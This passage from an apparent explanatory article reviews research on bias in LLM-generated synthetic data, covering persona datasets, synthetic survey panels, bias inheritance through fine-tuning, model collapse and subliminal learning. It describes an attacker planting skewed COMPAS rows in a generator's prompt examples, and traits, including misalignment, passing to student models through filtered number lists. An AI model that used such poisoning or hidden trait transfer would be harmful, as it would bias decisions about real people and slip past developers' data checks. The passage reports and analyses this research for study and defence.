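The official graduate figures cover recent graduates, while the dataset covers all ages. But when Bae compared only personas aged 23 to 26, the gap for education graduates grew. The sex figures depend on how the 2,120 job titles are sorted into nine official classes. A hand-checked sorting moved the overall measure just past Bae's passing threshold, but the dataset still had too many women in male-dominated jobs.

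The US dataset has a similar pattern. Women make up about half of its construction labourers, compared with about 4 per cent in the American Community Survey. The French dataset shows no large deviation, but the comparison was limited to six broad occupational groups, which can hide differences.

These errors counter the stereotype instead of exaggerating it, so they might suit a balanced dataset but not a simulation of the Korean labour market. The military figure is hard to defend for either purpose, since young Korean men must serve. Bae could not determine whether the flattening was NVIDIA's deliberate choice, a tendency of the language model or a default setting in the software.

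### The same dataset against four sets of figures

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, studied the same Korean dataset but asked how far the verdict depends on the official figures. They combined sex, six age groups and 17 provinces into 204 cells. With q for a cell's share of the dataset and p for its official share, they computed

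distance = ½ × Σ |q − p|

The sum is over all the cells. A distance of 0.018 means that no group made up of these cells can be more than 1.8 percentage points too large or too small.

| Official figures used as the reference | Distance |
|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 0.0181 |
| Census 2024, all residents | 0.0142 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.0075 |
| Census 2024, Korean nationals | 0.0056 |

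The dataset is the same in every row, but the largest distance is more than three times the smallest, partly because the population aged. People over 70 make up 15.2 per cent of the personas, the same share as among registered adults in January 2025. By April 2026, their share of registered adults had risen to 16.3 per cent. Someone who compared the personas only with the later register would conclude that the dataset underrepresents older people, when it may just reflect an earlier date.

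Korea's full census includes about 1.9 million adult foreign residents, whom the register leaves out. Before calling their absence a bias, a developer has to decide whether a dataset of people in Korea should include them.

All these distances are small compared with the gaps of 20 points or more that Bae found for occupations. Even the largest is comparable to the margin of error in a survey of about 2,900 people.

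### Weighting after generation

If the proportions are wrong, a developer can correct them after generation by giving each record a weight:

weight = the group's share of the population ÷ its share of the dataset

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 personas contains 800 graduates, but only 40 per cent of the population has a degree. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and each non-graduate gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The graduates' weights add up to 400 and the non-graduates' to 600, which matches the population's 40 and 60 per cent shares.

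The correction makes the dataset less informative, because most of the result now depends on 200 people. Statisticians express this as the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500, half the original number. If the developer applies the weights by changing how often each record is drawn for training, the student model is trained on each non-graduate's description six times as often as each graduate's, and any mistakes or clichés in those 200 descriptions are repeated as well.

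The developer can replace 400 graduates with 400 newly generated non-graduates, which gives the right proportions and keeps the full 1,000 records. This is usually not possible with a survey. Generating new records is also the only remedy when a group is missing entirely. Weighting could not add women to the all-male personas from Llama 3.2, because the formula would divide by zero.

With several attributes, there are two common ways to set the weights. Cell poststratification applies the formula to every combination of attributes, such as women over 70 in Seoul. Raking uses only the totals for each attribute. It corrects the shares by sex, then by age group, then by province, and repeats until all the totals match.

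Song and Hong applied raking and poststratification to the Korean dataset, using the register from April 2026. Raking reduced the dataset's distance from the register from 0.0181 to 0.0073, and poststratification removed it. The dataset was already close to the register, so the weights stayed between 0.87 and 1.24 and reduced the effective size by only about 0.2 per cent.

Raking would not correct the sex ratio among the nurses. The dataset already has the correct numbers of women (500) and nurses (100), so every weight would stay at 1. Poststratification would give the 50 female nurses a weight of 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 and the 50 male nurses a weight of 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, but it requires an official table of occupation by sex.

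### What sampling and weighting cannot repair

Many combinations have no such table. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that real-world datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct complete, realistic people from them. One table might give religion by region and another occupation by region. Even together, they don't show how religion and occupation are related within a region, and neither sampling nor weighting can recover that. The designers have to assume that the two are unrelated or leave one of them to the language model. If they leave it to the model, the financiers could again be disproportionately Jewish, as Le Jeune and colleagues found in model-written stories.

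A model can also write a stereotyped description of a correctly sampled person, as in the nurses' biographies. Weighting the descriptions doesn't remove the stereotypes, because it changes only how much each description counts.

NVIDIA instructs the model to avoid stereotypes, though such instructions had only modest effects in earlier experiments. It also tells the model to convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions without naming the heritage. This may lead the model to rely on familiar foods and festivals, and it makes the result harder to check with a keyword search.

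The fourth step requires very specific health conditions, but the published prompt supplies no health data. It includes the person's age, background, interests and personality, and the model chooses the illness. The model could skew these choices as GPT-4 did with its invented patients, so a dataset could have the right number of people in every census group but the wrong distribution of disease among them.

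### Two identities, but only one used

A persona with the right details helps only if the generator uses them all. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested this with 15 waves of a large US opinion panel. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, estimated how people with one, two or three demographic traits had answered each question. The real answers were available for every group with at least 20 respondents.

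The test uses the models' errors to infer which traits they use. Suppose a model's estimate of agreement with some statement is 10 points too high for Black respondents and 6 points too low for Republicans. If it uses both traits, its estimate for Black Republicans should be about 4 points too high. If it ignores party, the error should stay near 10 points.

Across the eight models, the error for a single trait gave a better match than the combination of both traits in 75 to 81 per cent of comparisons. Some of that is chance, because either of the two traits can provide the match. In a calibration with GPT-4o-mini's errors, a single trait would match better 40 per cent of the time if the model combined both traits perfectly and 84 per cent if it always ignored one. The results are much closer to 84 per cent. With three traits, the full combination gave the best match in only 8 to 10 per cent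 of cases.

Real people's opinions reflect a combination of their traits. The views of Black Republicans, for instance, tend to differ from the national average by roughly the sum of the differences for Black people and for Republicans. The squared distance from the average was 2.5 times as large for groups that shared three traits as for groups that shared one.

The models were most likely to drop race and religion, which had the strongest links with real opinions. Within those categories, they tended to drop minority identities such as Black, Hispanic or Jewish and to keep the majority ones. Telling a model to integrate both identities, or to reason step by step, did not help. The two open models that the team could examine before post-training already favored other identities over race and religion, so the cause probably lies in pretraining.

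This does not explain most of the models' inaccuracy. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up the real figures for single groups, the result was very accurate. Adding up the models' own estimates was no better than asking the models about the combination directly, because they were already wrong about the single groups. The test used short lists of traits and American multiple-choice questions from 2017 to 2021, so a full Nemotron persona, with a career and hobbies, might work differently.

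The finding suggests that including the right number of Black Republicans in a dataset is not enough to represent them. If the generator relies mostly on the party label, their texts may read like those of Republicans in general.

### Survey panels with exaggerated groups

Companies and researchers also use personas in place of survey respondents. These synthetic panels allow an unusually direct test, because real people have answered the same questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with responses to the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave each model a real respondent's demographic details and a question.

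The overall distribution of answers was close to the real one when the team asked for a probability for each option. Predictions for individuals were much less useful. A lookup table that returned the usual answer for people with the same demographics was right for 59 per cent of the US answers, and the best model only matched it. For the World Values Survey, the table scored 39 per cent and the models 17 to 28 per cent.

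The models also treated group membership as far too decisive. To measure this, the team used the share of variation that a group label explains:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

A value of 0 means that knowing someone's group does not help predict their answer, and 1 means that it fully determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 per cent for real people and 60 to 69 per cent for the models. The larger models exaggerated the link between group and answer at least as much as the smallest one, and often more.

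Such errors can change a decision, for example when a charity wants to know which age group cares most about an issue. The models made the gaps between groups look two to four times as large as they were, and in tasks like this they picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

This exaggeration is compatible with the finding that models ignore traits, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos found both. The models they tested exaggerated the effect of most single traits, such as gender and party, but failed to combine two of them. A persona can therefore exaggerate one of its traits while neglecting the others.

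*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer panels, distinguishes two sources of error. A synthetic panel may not represent the population, and even a representative panel may give wrong answers. Census sampling and demographic weighting address only the first problem. For the second, the paper cites a 2024 comparison in which 48 per cent of the statistical relationships in synthetic answers differed significantly from those in real answers, and about a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction.

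Researchers disagree about whether more detailed personas would help. Bai and colleagues found that detail made simulated personalities more realistic. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that no amount of detail is enough, because the same person follows different norms in different situations, as a nurse might on the ward and at home. They prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas can't reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that depends on its particular circumstances. Their alternative lets the context change which identity is active. It produced behaviour that varied with context but still did not fully match that of real people.

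A developer who uses personas to write training text can apply Chen and colleagues' measure. If the personas ask a chatbot for advice, for example, the developer can label the topic and tone of each request, calculate how much of the variation the persona's age, sex or ethnicity explains, and compare the result with the same calculation on a sample of real requests. A much higher figure for the synthetic requests would mean that the model relies too heavily on demographic labels when it writes them, even if every group has the right number of personas.

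## Fine-tuning on biased synthetic text: the bias inheritance experiments

A skew in a synthetic dataset matters mainly because of what a student model learns from it, but few of the audits described so far trained a student. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They mixed generated and real text in fixed proportions, fine-tuned a model on each mixture and tested it on biographies, job candidates, salaries and stories. They use the term "bias inheritance" for the passing on of a generator's social biases through synthetic training data, including any amplification.

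### The bias ratio

The experiments vary the share of generated text in the training set:

bias ratio = synthetic training examples ÷ all training examples

Li and colleagues set the bias ratio at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The name can mislead, because every generated text counts as biased, whatever it contains.

For the gender experiments, the real text came from Bias in Bios. The training set had 3,600 biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, and the real ones were half about men and half about women. The student learned to identify the occupation. If the generator made 98 per cent of its nurses women, as in the earlier example, about 314 of 600 nurse biographies would be about women at a bias ratio of 5 per cent, and 444 at a ratio of 50 per cent.

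For the culture experiments, the team used 2,833 examples based on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions and answers from international opinion surveys.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the synthetic text and was then fine-tuned on it. Because the generator and the student were the same model, the student had all of the generator's tendencies before fine-tuning. The experiments can therefore show whether training on its own output strengthens a model's bias, but not whether bias passes to a model that lacked it. Li and colleagues leave training on another model's output to future work.

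### Seven prompts for a biography

The team classifies biased text by three features of the prompt. A contextual prompt describes one person, while a contrastive prompt describes two and makes the generator choose between them. A single prompt mentions one characteristic, and an intersectional prompt combines several. An explicit prompt states the group, and an implicit prompt only suggests it through a person's name. Because a name such as João suggests both a gender and a culture, implicit prompts are always intersectional, which leaves six kinds of prompt instead of eight. A seventh, neutral kind gives only the occupation.

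| Kind of prompt | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A biography of a nurse |
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female nurse |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of a person named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are nurses in the same hospital: a biography of the outstanding one |
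| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, for a woman of 20 with an Arabic cultural background and a man of 40 with a Chinese one |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, for two nurses named María and Wei |

The name-only prompt, as printed, doesn't mention an occupation, and the paper doesn't explain how the resulting biographies got their labels. If the team put each biography into an existing question and kept the original answer, a biography of a music teacher named João could carry the label "dentist". Li and colleagues rank this prompt among the most harmful, along with the explicit contrastive prompts, and wrong labels could account for some of that harm.

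In the culture experiments, the model either answered survey questions in a role such as "a person influenced by Spanish culture" or judged which of two people would agree more with a statement. When it played a role, its answers matched the survey answers only about 35 to 60 per cent of the time, and less often for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Spanish and Portuguese. Much of what the team counts as cultural bias is therefore error about what people think.

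### Occupations and salaries

Adding generated biographies made the student better at naming men's occupations and worse at naming women's, with every kind of prompt and at every ratio. The changes were small. On the team's charts, accuracy ranges from about 80 to 82 per cent for men and from about 84.5 to 87 per cent for women.

The student was more accurate on women's biographies to begin with, so when its accuracy rose for men and fell for women, the gap between them narrowed. It became fairer by the measure of equal accuracy, even though it was now less accurate on women's biographies than before. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a widening gap between a majority and a minority.

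The test set had 900 biographies of each gender, so one percentage point is nine biographies. The consistent direction makes the result only somewhat more convincing, because each comparison uses the same test set and the same model trained without generated text. If that model happened to do well on women's biographies, every mixture would appear to reduce performance on them.

The student models recommended yearly salaries for people described in real biographies, 60 for each occupation and roughly half of them about men. Fine-tuning on generated text raised the recommended salaries for both genders, but men's rose more. On the charts, men's averages range from about $115,000 to $135,000, and women's from about $100,000 to $115,000. The gap widened with every prompt except the contrastive implicit one. The men and women in the test had different careers, which may justify part of the original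 gap but can't explain why it grew.

### Who gets hired

In the hiring test, the model read that all the candidates had similar qualifications, then chose one of eight names, one male and one female from each of the four cultures. The team repeated this 60 times for each of the six occupations. A model without preferences would pick each type of candidate in about 45 of the 360 trials.

The student models were trained on biographies meant to vary gender, but their choices also shifted by culture. They picked Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often, and Spanish men gained more than Spanish women. The ratio at which the men's extra gain was clearest is uncertain. Li and colleagues now report 5 and 10 per cent, but an earlier version of their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reported 20 and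 50 per cent.

The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in hiring, even though it mentions no group. Given this prompt, Llama wrote mostly about women for five of the six occupations, including professors and software engineers, and mostly about men for the sixth, architects. A student model that simply copied the proportions in this text should have favoured women. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning brought out associations from pretraining. Alternatively, the generated biographies of women may have been so similar that the student learned little about the variety among real women. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

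### Where a little biased text helped

The team tested the cultural students on 16 public datasets for detecting content such as hate speech, spam or insults. Average F1 scores usually improved at ratios of 10 and 20 per cent on tasks that the team considered only indirectly related to bias. Scores on directly related tasks fell even at low ratios, and fell further as the ratio rose. Most changes were no more than a few points.

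The division into direct and indirect tasks is debatable. The team counted a dataset for identifying misogyny, and another about hatred of immigrants and women, as indirect, but counted general insults as direct. The comparison also uses different tasks in different languages, and for Chinese it only compares spam detection with bias detection. A safer conclusion is that generated text can improve a student model on one task while making it worse on another, so an average over many tasks may hide the decline.

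In the last test, the student models wrote stories about characters with names from the four cultures, and the team measured the share of negative adjectives. This share fell at every ratio for Spanish characters but rose noticeably for Arabic characters at ratios of 20 and 50 per cent.

### Other models, other directions

Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with GPT-4o-mini on a much larger scale, replacing half of 89,600 real biographies, split equally between men and women, with generated ones. This time the student model chose women more often, and their share was between about 75 and 90 per cent on the charts. It also recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. Men's salaries were still higher on average, so the training narrowed the pay gap while making hiring less equal.

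The team attributes this to post-training, which may have taught GPT-4o-mini to favour previously disadvantaged groups. Four Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama, with men's salaries rising more and fewer women being hired. The salary gap generally widened with model size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went in the opposite direction on both tests. A developer therefore can't predict from one model's results which group another model will favour after training on its own text.

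### How close this is to ordinary practice

Most of the synthetic text came from prompts designed to bring out bias. Few developers would build a dataset by asking which of two nurses is outstanding, so the contrastive results are evidence of how such text affects a student model, but not of how biased ordinary generated text is. The neutral prompt and the request for "a female nurse" are much closer to ordinary practice, since a developer would write the latter to fix the gender split. The large effect of that request on hiring is the best reason in the paper for concern about ordinary datasets.

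The experiments lack a control that isolates the effect of bias. The mixtures differ from the real data in bias, but also in style, variety and length, since every generated biography is supposed to have 100 words. A suitable control would contain the same amount of generated text with the group differences removed. Without it, part of the drop in accuracy for women could come from training on generated text of any kind.

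Fine-tuning on 3,600 examples is also a small intervention compared with pretraining on a corpus such as SYNTH. But it resembles the recruitment firm's project, in which a model has to learn one task from a few thousand biographies.

### A warning, a mask and a loss

Li and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which they applied during fine-tuning.

The token method puts the warning "The following text may contain bias" before each generated text. The team hopes that the model will then treat the text with caution. The warning may also work like one of CTRL's control codes, in which case the model would learn to write that kind of text after the warning and do so less without it.

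The mask method replaces group words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder. For gender, it also masks names and changes "he" and "she" to "they".

The loss method adds a penalty to the usual training loss. With φ for the student's internal representation of a question and its answer, the penalty is

alignment loss = (average φ of the real text − average φ of the generated text)²

The penalty leaves the generated text unchanged but alters how the student represents it, so that real and generated text look more alike on average. Matching averages can still hide differences between groups. Suppose one part of the representation measures how much authority a text gives its subject. If real texts score 1 for both genders, and generated texts score 2 for men and 0 for women in equal numbers, both averages are 1 and the penalty is zero.

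| Remedy | Where it worked best | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning token | Naming women's occupations; several salary tests | Hiring, apart from a modest gain at a ratio of 5 per cent; some contrastive text |
| Masking | Cultural classification at 5 per cent | Salaries at higher ratios; bias that doesn't depend on explicit group words |
| Alignment loss | Hiring at 5 to 20 per cent; nearly all salary tests | Some kinds of text at 50 per cent; cultural text that already resembled the real data |

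All three methods restored some of the lost accuracy on women's biographies. None worked well on the data in which the model had answered survey questions as a member of a named culture. The real and generated examples in that data had the same questions and differed only in the answers, so the penalty had little to correct. Results for the stories were unstable. With GPT-4o-mini, masking raised men's salaries and their share of hires, but a gap between men and women remained.

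The statistical support is also weak. The team reports p-values of 0.036 for the token, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the loss. A standard correction for testing three remedies lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and all three p-values are above that.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers also have to address bias when they generate the data. Masking requires knowing which words carry the bias, and a student model can acquire a trait even from text unrelated to that trait.

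### Skewed examples in the prompt

Bias can also enter a dataset through the examples a developer puts in the prompt. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested this with tables in which each row describes a person. They gave four open models up to 100 example rows and had them generate 5,000 new ones.

As the share of Black people in the examples rose, their share in the generated rows rose roughly in a straight line, and more steeply with 80 examples than with 20. Developers add examples to make the output more realistic, but this also increases the influence of any skew in the examples.

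The models also reproduced biases tied to combinations of race and gender. In one test, the researchers made high incomes more common among Black women and White men in the examples, and less common among White women and Black men. The generated data showed the same pattern, and it grew stronger with more examples. Such a pattern can be hidden in counts by gender or race alone because the differences cancel out.

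The team then imagined an attacker who supplies some of the examples in the prompt. They used COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants and whether they reoffended. The attacker's rows described African-American defendants who had reoffended but whose records were otherwise plausible and moderate. If the attacker supplies 60 per cent of the 80 examples, 48 rows are planted. The team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the generated data and tested it on real defendants.

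| Generator | Planted examples (%) | F1 on real data | Racial gap in generated data (points) | Racial gap in predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0 | 0.59 | 13 | 12 |
| Granite-8B | 60 | 0.57 | 33 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.52 | 19 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 0.55 | 43 | 35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 | 0.54 | 14 | 23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60 | 0.53 | 41 | 43 |
| Qwen-70B | 0 | 0.56 | 51 | 34 |
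| Qwen-70B | 60 | 0.56 | 85 | 57 |

The gap in outcome rates between African-American defendants and everyone else grew by 17 to 30 points in the predictions, while F1 barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall performance would have missed it. F1 had little room to fall, though, because guessing scores about 0.5 when the two outcomes are similarly common, and even a classifier trained on real data reached only 0.62.

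Removing race from the classifier's inputs reduced the gap, but the gap still grew slightly as the share of planted examples rose, probably because other columns contained some of the same information.

The effect on predictions was less consistent elsewhere. With Mixtral and income data, the gap was 16 points with no planted examples and 14 with 60 per cent planted. The paper also reports two different starting gaps for a random forest trained on Granite's COMPAS data, 12 points in one comparison and 52 in another. In the second comparison, the gap fell to 41 points with planted examples, but it grew for three other types of classifier. The experiments therefore give better evidence for the direction of the effect on generated data than for the size of the effect on any particular classifier.

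Recasens and colleagues also tested ways to clean the prompt. The most reliable method removed examples one at a time until the groups had nearly equal outcome rates. When 30 per cent of the examples were planted, this cut the gap in predictions from 32 to 12 points for Granite, but only from 43 to 36 for Qwen. An instruction to balance the outcomes reduced Qwen's gap to 5 points, but its F1 was 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for the other methods.

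A hospital could cause this kind of bias by accident, without any attacker, if its sample notes came mainly from one group of patients. Prompts for generating free text often contain far fewer examples, such as the three real documents in each of Zhao and Field's prompts, so each prompt may bias the output less. But if every prompt draws from the same skewed collection, changing the examples between requests won't correct the skew.

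### Training on generated text again and again

Text that a model writes today may end up in the training data of its successor. Li and colleagues simulated this with five rounds of generation and fine-tuning, using the neutral prompt and a bias ratio of 50 per cent. In each round they sampled 3,600 real biographies and mixed them with the new synthetic ones.

Accuracy fell for both genders over the rounds, including for men, whose results had improved at first. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. On the charts, men's averages lie between about $121,000 and $125,000 and women's between about $102,000 and $104,000, so the gap grew by roughly $6,000 at most. The model chose Arabic candidates less and less often. It chose Spanish candidates more often, but that increase just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

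Early research on repeated training was concerned with the general quality of the models, not bias. Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first and the text drifts away from the original human distribution.

Suppose men make up 2 per cent of the nurses a model writes about, and it writes 100 nurse biographies to train a student model. There is a 13 per cent chance that none of them is about a man. In that case, a student that copied the proportions exactly would never write about a male nurse, and neither would any model trained only on its output. With 1,000 biographies, at least one would almost certainly be about a man, but the share of men would still vary randomly from one round of training to the next. If it reached zero, it could not recover without new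 data.

The choice of temperature can steadily shift a model's output in one direction. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3, sampling at T = 0.9 produces "she" about 72 per cent of the time. If each new model learns the share in the previous model's output and generates text at the same temperature, the share reaches about 81 per cent after five rounds, although no single round changes it by more than a few points.

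### How much real text is enough

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse depends on whether earlier data is kept. Errors can grow without limit if each round replaces the previous dataset with generated text, but they stay bounded if each round adds the new text to the real and synthetic data from all earlier rounds. The paper proves this for linear models, which are much simpler than language models.

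With accumulation, the real text stays in the training data but makes up a shrinking share. If a developer starts with 3,600 real biographies and adds 3,600 generated ones in every round, only a sixth of the data is real after five rounds. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to prevent degradation. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, quotes researchers who hold that degradation persists unless synthetic text becomes a vanishing part of the training data. It also describes results in which accumulation avoids runaway error even as the real share approaches zero.

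Avoiding collapse is not the same as avoiding bias. Li and colleagues used 50 per cent real text in every round, and the salary gap still widened. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose real data contains a 10-point gap between two groups, and every model shows a gap 1.2 times as large as the one in its training data. With g for the current model's gap and γ for the bias ratio, the next model's gap is

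next gap = 1.2 × [(1 − γ) × 10 + γ × g]

A model trained only on real data starts with a gap of 12 points. With γ = 0.5, the gap rises to 13.2, then 13.9, and levels off at 15. With γ = 1, it reaches about 30 points after five more rounds and keeps growing. In this simple model, real text limits the bias, but the limit is higher than the gap in the real data. If the factor were 1 instead of 1.2, the gap would stay at 10 however much synthetic text the developer used.

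*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a more general analysis. Bias stays more stable when people label a larger share of the samples and when training is well calibrated, meaning that a model's output is about as skewed as its training data. Wyllie and colleagues (2024) also studied fairness across generations of models.

### Does bias grow before quality falls?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias grows before a model becomes visibly worse, so ordinary quality checks may not catch it in time. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 real biographies from Bias in Bios, with an equal number for each of 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies for five rounds of further training.

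In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was human-written. In the few-shot version, it received three real biographies and wrote a new one. Neither version specified a gender, but names and pronouns in the human text could reveal one. The researchers either kept training the same model from round to round or started afresh each round with the newly generated text.

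Their test gives the student a real biography and two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the accuracy on women's biographies from that on men's, then combined the differences:

gap = √(average of the squared differences)

If the difference is +10 points for one occupation and −20 for another, the combined gap is √((100 + 400) ÷ 2), or 15.8 points. Squaring stops a bias towards men in one job from cancelling a bias towards women in another. The experiments used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent, to measure general ability.

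After training on the real biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and the MMLU score was 42.1 per cent.

| Training and text | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 1 (%) | MMLU after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | 15.8 | 19.4 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| Continued, few-shot | 16.4 | 13.5 | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| Afresh, seeded | 17.5 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| Afresh, few-shot | 16.4 | 18.9 | 41.5 | 37.3 |

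The first round supports their argument. The gap grew by 3 to 4 points in all four versions, while MMLU fell by at most 1.6. The later rounds of continued training support it less well, because by then the model had lost much of its general ability. In the continued few-shot version, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank. By the fifth, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU and named fewer occupations correctly for everyone, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

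The gender gap changed a lot for some occupations. In the continued seeded version, the model went from recognising female nurses 9 points better than male ones to 43 points better. But single figures like this are unreliable. When the researchers started afresh with seeded text, the same gap was 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth.

Qwen2.5-0.5B is also tiny by current standards, and larger models may lose their abilities more slowly or amplify bias differently. But the experiment is closer to ordinary practice than most of Li and colleagues' prompts, because the gap grew without any prompt designed to produce it.

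Perplexity, a common measure of training progress, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continued seeded version even though both fairness and general ability got worse. The researchers computed it on each round's own training text, which probably became easier to predict as the model repeated its own patterns. A developer who trains in rounds can avoid being misled by keeping a fixed set of human-written biographies out of training and measuring accuracy on it separately for men and women in each occupation.

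## Subliminal learning: traits passed on by unrelated text

Toxicity filters, judge models and masking group words all depend on finding the bias in the text. This was possible in the bias inheritance experiments, where most of the prompts made the bias explicit. In *Nature* in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning, in which a student model acquired a preference for an animal from lists of numbers generated by a model with that preference. Inspecting the lists reveals no sign of it.

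### Owls in lists of numbers

Researchers gave a generator model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, telling it to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, filtered the output, and fine-tuned a student on what remained. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it showed the same preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs with code and written reasoning.

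Hadley and Gultepe (2026) follow this design closely in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. A typical request gives five numbers, such as 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372, and asks for up to ten more. Their filter keeps an answer only if it contains only whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, which excludes the word "owl". They collected 30,000 answers per animal and measured preferences with 50 questions. For a control dataset, they sent the same requests to the same model without the instruction. If fine-tuning on numbers were enough to change a model's favourite animal, students trained on the control data would change too.

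*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two models named each animal before and after this kind of training.

| Animal the generator loved | Qwen 2.5 7B, before (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B, after (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, before (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
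| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The "after" figures are averages over runs that varied widely. For tigers in Qwen, the standard deviation was 25.9 points, more than the average. Llama hardly changed except for owls. Yet Hadley and Gultepe, who used the same Llama model with their own prompts and training settings, trained students that named the chosen animal almost every time. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of the set-up.

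Harmful traits can be passed on too. When Liu and colleagues used a malicious generator, 29.5 per cent of the Qwen student's valid answers were misaligned, compared with none before training.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

A model uses many of the same parameters for everything it writes, so a change that increases its preference for owls can also slightly change the numbers it picks. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a student model trained on those numbers can acquire the preference. Both parameters start at 0. The model's preference for owls equals a, and its tendency to write the number 87 equals a + b.

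Suppose training gives the generator a preference for owls by raising a to 1. This also raises its tendency to write 87 to 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains only to match the generator on 87. Both parameters affect that output equally, so training raises them equally until a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The student now matches the generator on 87 and has acquired half of the generator's preference for owls.

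In a student from another family, the tendency to write 87 might equal b − a. Training it to match the generator would then move its parameters to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, and its preference for owls would weaken. The same numbers have opposite effects on the two students because their parameters link owls and numbers differently.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about students that share the generator's starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Let Δ be the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the generator, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output used for training. For small changes, the generator's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small gradient step to reduce that difference changes the student's parameters in proportion to

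JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the step goes in the generator's direction:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the generator, whatever the outputs are about. It points at least partly towards the generator unless JΔ is zero. If the generator acquired its trait through one small gradient step, Δ is the direction that strengthens the trait, and the student's step strengthens it too.

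The theorem assumes identical starting parameters and small changes. It covers only the student's first step, not the thousands of steps in real training, and it doesn't guarantee an effect of any particular size. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't cover a generator with a system prompt, because the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the pull lasts, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The generator learned the digits through the first ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the generator, saw only images of random noise and learned to match the generator's three spare outputs.

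Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78 per cent of the time. Removing that small component from each step reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

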